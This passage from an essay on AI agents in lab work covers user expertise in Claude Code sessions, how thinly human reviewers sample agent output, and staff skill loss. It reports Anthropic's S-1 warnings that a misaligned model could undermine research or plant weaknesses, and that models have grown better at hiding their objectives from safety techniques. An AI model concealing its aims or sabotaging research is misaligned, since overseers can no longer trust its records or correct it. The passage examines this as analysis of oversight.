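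The Claude Code sessions give some idea of what these people contribute. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Users who knew more about the task also got more from each instruction. Claude typically took 12 actions in response to an expert's prompt, compared with five for a novice's.

Novices achieved what Anthropic calls verified success, meaning success backed by evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions. The rate was 28–33% for everyone at intermediate level or above. Most of the benefit therefore came from basic competence, and deep expertise added only a little. When a lab loses an expert, a competent colleague with an agent may do nearly as well on routine work.

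Experts had a larger advantage in sessions that ran into trouble. Their verified success rate in these sessions was 15%, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without writing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. But a typical session had only about four exchanges, and most users were presumably not training frontier models. Claude also judged both the users' expertise and the outcomes, and may have rated people as experts partly because their sessions went well.

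Checking the agents' work is a separate problem, because no team can read all of it. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August. According to IT之家, its monitoring system marks about 100,000 conversations a week for a further check, and about 50 of those go to a human reviewer. The system looks for dangerous behaviour rather than mistakes in research, but the numbers show how little of the agents' work anyone sees. Labs then depend on a small group of people to choose what to look at and to recognise subtle faults in it.

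Anthropic treats this as a risk to its business. In its S-1, it says that "our models write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that it could lose sight of its own operations as it relies more on Claude. A misaligned model could undermine the research or introduce weaknesses into the company's systems or the training of later models. Anthropic also says its models have become better at hiding their objectives or behaviour from some safety techniques, which makes a transcript a less reliable record of why a model did something.

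An ordinary misunderstanding could spread in the same way. If Claude writes training code, explains it to a new engineer and then reviews the engineer's changes, the same wrong assumption can pass through all three steps. A long-serving engineer who knows the system independently of Claude might notice the error, which makes that person more valuable than before. A reviewer model from another company would help somewhat, though models from different labs can miss the same errors.

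These risks are unlikely to make Anthropic slow down. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its S-1, the company's core plan is to have its models build their successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

### What staff stop learning

People acquire much of their tacit knowledge by doing work that agents now do for them. Hugging Face's team recognised a data-shuffling fault because it had once struggled with a similar one. If an agent had fixed the earlier fault in ten minutes, the team might not have recognised the later one. The share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. Users may therefore be getting less of this practice, although some have moved on to other kinds of work.

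*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how using an AI assistant affects learning. In the experiment, 52 mostly junior programmers worked on a task with a software library they didn't know, and half of them had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the task. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better in the quiz than those who let it do the work.

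The study covered one short task, so it doesn't show what happens to experienced engineers over several years. Agents could also give people more practice of a different kind. An engineer who can run fifty small experiments a month instead of five sees many more results. That should improve their research taste, as long as they predict each result first and compare it with what happened, rather than just reading the agent's summary.

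A lab can protect some of this learning by having new engineers diagnose some faults themselves before they see the agent's answer, much as junior weapons designers had to defend their proposals to senior colleagues. The delay matters little when the fault is in a small test run. But when thousands of chips are idle, few managers will wait for a new engineer to try first, so new engineers may get the least practice with the failures that matter most.
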